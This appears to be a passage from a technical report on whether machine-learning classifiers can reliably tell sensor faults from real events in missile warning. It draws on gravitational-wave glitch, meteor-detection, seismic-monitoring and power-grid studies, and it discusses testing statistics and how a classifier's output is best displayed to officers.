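A classifier that relies on health sensors can recognise a hardware fault only if at least one of those sensors responds to it. LIGO uses a program called iDQ to compare the main signal with many auxiliary sensors. According to Álvarez-López and colleagues, iDQ is extremely effective when at least one of those sensors has registered the disturbance, but cannot identify it otherwise. Most short glitches, including blips, leave no trace in the auxiliary sensors. LIGO's scientists can judge these only by the shape of the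 main signal and by comparison with other observatories.

A second instrument can help when the health data don't. The Geostationary Lightning Mapper, a camera on the American weather satellites GOES-16 and GOES-17, takes 500 frames a second to record lightning, and it also picks up bolides, which are very bright meteors. *An Automated Bolide Detection Pipeline for GOES GLM* (Smith, Morris and colleagues, 2021) describes software that searches the camera's data for bolides. Lightning and sunlight reflected from water cause many false detections. A cluster of hot pixels on GOES-17 causes more, and these appear at two fixed places in the Pacific because the satellite turns 180 degrees twice a year.

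Where both satellites watch the same area, comparing the positions they report can distinguish a meteor from lightning. The standard software assumes that every flash is about 10 km above the ground, but bolides typically shine at about 80 km. If the satellites view a meteor from opposite sides, each at 45 degrees from the vertical, each places it about 70 km too far away, so the reported positions are about 140 km apart. For lightning, the two positions agree. A hot pixel on one satellite produces no matching detection on the other.

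### False events in nuclear-test monitoring

The nuclear test-ban treaty organisation (CTBTO) uses a worldwide network of seismic stations to look for underground nuclear tests. Its software combines detections from several stations into a proposed event, such as an earthquake or an explosion, and experts then review it. The times of unrelated detections sometimes fit a single event by chance. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021) calculates that, with its own method of combining detections, each station can have about 500 false detections a day, or one every three minutes, before chance combinations produce more than one false event a day.

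Experts reject many of these events because a station that should have detected them didn't. If five working stations each had an independent 90% chance of detecting an event of the reported size, all five would miss only 1 in 100,000 real events of that size. The automatic software uses only data from the stations that did detect something.

In *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) built classifiers that also use the silent stations. Their data contained 587,407 proposed events from 2013 to 2023, and experts had rejected more than 58% of them. They tested the classifiers on 61,658 events from the final year of the data, with the threshold set to keep 95% of the valid ones.

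| Information the classifier used | False events rejected |
|---|---|
| Depth, magnitude and number of stations | 30.2% |
| The same, plus arrival times and signal strengths | 34.6% |
| The same, plus how well the detecting and silent stations fit the event | 59.2% |
| The same, plus each station's raw record, in a more flexible classifier | 71.7% |

Most of the improvement came from comparing the stations' responses with what physics predicts. A missile warning system could do the same by checking whether the other satellites and radars that should have detected the reported missile did detect it. The software would have to know which of them were working, or it would treat the lack of a detection from a failed radar as evidence against a real attack.

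These results are only indirect evidence about hardware faults, because most of the false events come from wrongly combined detections. The classifiers also learned from labels that experts supplied, so they may repeat any mistakes the experts made.

The CTBTO's own program, NET-VISA, searches for the set of events that best explains all the detections. An early news report by NDTV credited its predecessor, VISA, with cutting missed events by 60%. More recent gains are much smaller. Shashkin (2025), in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, reports that changing the program's built-in expectations about where events occur raised a measure of overlap with a reference bulletin from 0.770 to 0.780 and lowered a combined measure of errors from 0.233 to 0.228. The combined measure counts a missed event about ten times as heavily as a false one.

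Comparisons with the older software also depend on how much evidence is required to accept an event. NET-VISA outperformed it in a review by the CTBTO (2023), but some of the events NET-VISA accepted didn't meet the organisation's standard criteria. Applying those criteria to its output reduced its performance by 5%.

### The shortage of labelled examples

The seismic classifiers could learn from a decade of expert decisions, but collecting enough examples of rare events takes much longer. The first version of the meteor software used hand-written filters. In a little over a year it produced about 64,000 detections, of which fewer than 2% matched known bolides, and people had to check the candidates by eye. This work, together with some bolides from other sources, yielded 1,310 confirmed examples in a training set of about 1.3 million clusters of light.

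The classifier that Smith and colleagues trained on this set was far better. Between 41% and 46% of its detections matched known bolides, and it found between 72% and 74% of the bolides on their list. It reported about five candidates per day, few enough for people to check them all. But raising the share of correct detections to 95% would have made it miss almost every bolide.

The results on the training data had looked much better than this because the set contained only 2% of the ordinary clusters. Suppose a test on such a set gives 90 correct detections and 10 false ones, so 90% of the detections are correct. With all the ordinary clusters included, the false detections rise fiftyfold to 500, and only 15% of the detections are correct.

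Simulation can fill gaps in the data, but the results may not carry over to real images. *Cosmic Ray Detection and Rejection for CSST* (2025) uses 21,978 simulated images from the Chinese Space Station Telescope to test a network that finds particle hits. The network's false detections came mainly from other artefacts, such as streak noise and oversaturated pixels. Many of the hits it missed were long tracks, the kind most easily mistaken for a moving object. Its performance also varied between the telescope's 18 imaging detectors, partly because their hardware differs.

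*Streak detection in the VST/OmegaCAM archive using deep learning* (2026) describes a classifier trained largely on artificial streaks drawn into telescope images. When its developers ran it on 2,357 real images, the most common false detections came from spikes around bright stars, overexposed stars, imperfect filters and stray light. The developers concluded that they needed another classifier just to reject these.

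For missile warning, examples of both hardware artefacts and real attacks are scarce. No recording of a real nuclear attack exists, so developers could add artificial missiles to real images, as the gravitational-wave researchers added artificial signals to real noise. This keeps the noise realistic, but the network may learn to recognise traces of the editing, which would be absent from images of a real missile.

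Records of faults are also poor, and NORAD kept none for its computers before June 1980. An event cannot be labelled until someone has found its cause. Experts still disagree about the Vela flash of 1979, so it is not a reliable example of either an artefact or an explosion.

### Faults that the classifier has never seen

New artefacts appear when an instrument or its surroundings change. *Hunting for new glitches in LIGO data using community science* (2025) reports that volunteers found rare classes of glitch that occurred only for short periods. It recommends adding a new class, "Vibration", to Gravity Spy. The volunteers noticed these patterns because they did not have to fit every glitch into an existing class.

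Álvarez-López and colleagues tested their classifier on classes of glitch that they had left out of its training, using about 30 glitches from each. It recognised about 97% of "Helix" glitches, which resemble classes it had learned. But it reported no glitch in more than half of the samples from several high-frequency classes, because its training had included no noise at those frequencies.

The three networks failed in a similar way on data from another detector, Virgo. On 200 Virgo glitches, they wrongly reported no glitch in more than 34%, 42% and 51% of samples, compared with at most 4.6% in the main test. The training data had included some older Virgo glitches, but not enough to prepare the networks for the newer ones. *Automatic classification pipeline for glitches in the Virgo detector* (2026) warns that Gravity Spy has the same problem with Virgo, and that the confidence Gravity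 Spy reports may be unreliable there too.

Even a correction to the data can make a classifier less accurate. LIGO adopted a new way to remove interference caused by the electricity supply. The change was barely visible in the spectrograms, but it reduced the accuracy of the classifier's first version on glitches from over 90% to about 75%. The developers solved this by training the next version on data with and without the correction. They could do this because they knew about the change in advance, which they would not with a hardware fault.

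Real events can be unfamiliar too, and an attack would have no precedent. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) tested new detection software on 24 seismic events in places with no recorded activity within 50 km. At a comparable rate of false events, the software detected six of them, the same number as the standard system. It did better than the standard system in places where earthquakes had happened before.

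The evidence that future faults will resemble past ones therefore covers only faults that recur on the same equipment. A classifier could learn to recognise a known hot pixel or a familiar kind of stray light. But the faults in this report that caused the most trouble, such as the failing chip of 1980, were new to the people who dealt with them.

### When an enemy imitates a fault

Unlike glitches and earthquakes, an attacker on a power grid may try to deceive the engineers who protect it. *The Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) compares 12 kinds of learned classifier for separating electrical faults from cyberattacks, and warns that attackers may imitate faults to stop protective equipment from acting or to make it act needlessly.

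Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* that electrical measurements alone are often not enough to tell a fault from an attack. Examples of failures are rare, and a false measurement sent by an attacker can look like a real disturbance. Their method compares the copies of a value at the measuring device, in the network message and in the control software's log. If all three agree but the value is abnormal, the likely cause is an equipment fault. If the message and the log agree but the device differs, someone may have changed the value on the way.

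The test covered five cases, which is enough to show how the method works but not how often it is right. In one case, a fault caused the failure, but an attacker had also lowered a value in the network message by about 4%, from 1,972,302 on the device to 1,896,739 in both the message and the log. The method blamed the failure on the attacker's false data.

A hardware fault alone could produce the same pattern, much as a failed chip did at NORAD in June 1980. A rule that attributes every such mismatch to an intruder would have mistaken that failure for a cyberattack. The comparison shows where the number changed, but someone has to inspect the equipment at that point to find out why.

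In missile warning, an enemy would gain most by making an attack look like a fault. Suppose that a stripe appears in half of a sensor's faults but in only 1 in 1,000 launches. Seeing the stripe then divides the odds of an attack, as opposed to a fault, by 500. If an enemy learns to produce the stripe in half of its attacks, the stripe no longer helps distinguish attacks from faults, but a classifier trained on accidental faults would still divide the odds of an attack by 500.

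To guard against this kind of evasion, Cohen and colleagues left the location of a seismic event out of the final classifier's inputs, although it would probably help to predict whether the event is real. A country that knew the classifier was more likely to reject events in certain places could hold its test there. Leaving location out makes the classifier somewhat less accurate in ordinary use.

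A satellite's health data are harder to fake than an image, because an enemy would have to affect the satellite's own temperature or voltage readings. But an enemy might also damage the sensor. The health data would then correctly show a fault, and a classifier that ignored the detection because of it would help the attacker. A sudden fault during a crisis is therefore a reason to check the other sensors at once.

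### What 300 tests without a miss can prove

Suppose that engineers show a classifier 300 launches and it misses none. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of such a perfect result would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

A miss rate of 1% or more would therefore produce a perfect result less than 5% of the time. Statisticians say in this case that the miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is three divided by the number of tests.

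| Tests without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

One miss changes the requirement considerably. To show a rate below 1%, engineers would then need about 470 tests instead of 300.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the 300 cases are 10 launches with 30 small variations of each, and a classifier that recognises one variation of a launch usually recognises the rest, there are only about 10 independent tests. The upper limit is then 26%.

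It also assumes that the tests represent what will happen in service. Suppose that 20% of real attacks would involve a weapon or a sensor fault that the tests left out. The 300 successes are no evidence of how the classifier would handle those attacks. If it missed all of them, and 1% of the rest, it would miss almost 21% of attacks.

False alarms are easier to measure than missed attacks. A satellite that takes a frame every ten seconds collects 30,000 real frames without an attack in three and a half days. Neighbouring frames resemble one another, so engineers would need recordings from different seasons and sensors, which they can get by waiting. They can't collect recordings of real attacks this way, so a developer may be able to show convincingly that a filter removes false alarms but have only simulations to show that it keeps real ones.

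### Three roles for the classifier

How much these weaknesses matter depends on how the system uses the classifier's output. The system could discard a detection that looks like a fault, lower its priority for human review, or leave the alarm unchanged and show the estimated probability of a fault beside it.

| Role | If the classifier takes a real attack for a fault | If it overlooks a fault |
|---|---|---|
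| Discard the detection | Nobody learns of the attack from that sensor | The false alarm goes ahead, as it would without the classifier |
| Lower its priority | The warning may come too late | The false alarm keeps its place in the list |
| Show a fault estimate beside the alarm | The officer sees the alarm but may not believe it | The officer may take the low estimate as confirmation of an attack |

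Discarding the events that a classifier judges false saves the most work, but it also loses some real ones. If the seismic test year had the same share of valid events as the whole data set, the best classifier would have removed about 25,800 false events and about 1,280 valid ones. The meteor software also discards candidates below a threshold, and so loses about a quarter of the known bolides. A meteor catalogue is still useful with gaps, but in missile warning, losing even one attack in a hundred would be hard to accept in exchange for fewer telephone calls, and 300 perfect tests couldn't rule out a loss rate that high.

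Lowering a detection's priority keeps it in the queue but can delay its review for too long. If ten cases come first and an analyst needs two minutes for each, the analyst will reach it after 20 minutes, but a missile from a nearby submarine leaves three to seven minutes. Ranking detections by priority suits work without such a deadline, such as deciding which sensor to inspect first or reviewing the previous night's detections.

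Showing the classifier's estimate beside the alarm keeps the existing warning intact, so it is the best choice for a system that may have only minutes to respond. It doesn't reduce the number of alarms, and automation bias can still lead officers to miss an attack when the estimate is wrong. If the classifier labels 5% of real attacks as faults, and officers accept half of these labels without checking, they will dismiss 2.5% of real attacks as a result.

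A low fault estimate can also mislead. In the main gravitational-wave test, the high-mass network raised no flag for 96.6% of clean samples and 2.3% of glitches, so the absence of a flag multiplied the odds that the data were clean by a factor of 42. On the Virgo glitches, the network missed about 42%. If it had flagged clean Virgo data as rarely as clean test samples, the absence of a flag would have multiplied those odds by only 2.3. An officer who sees "no fault found" can't tell which factor applies, because that depends on whether the fault is of a kind the classifier has learned to detect. The display should show "no known fault pattern" instead, and never convert a low fault estimate into a high probability of attack.

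The CTBTO has run new software, NET-VISA, alongside its unchanged standard system, and its analysts use the NET-VISA bulletin to improve the reviewed one. *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, 2023) reports that the organisation was still developing the program that year. A warning centre could similarly record a fault estimate for every alarm and compare it with the cause that engineers later found. Over the years, this would produce the labelled examples of faults that are missing today. It would not produce any examples of attacks, so the estimate would have to accompany the alarm rather than replace or suppress it.
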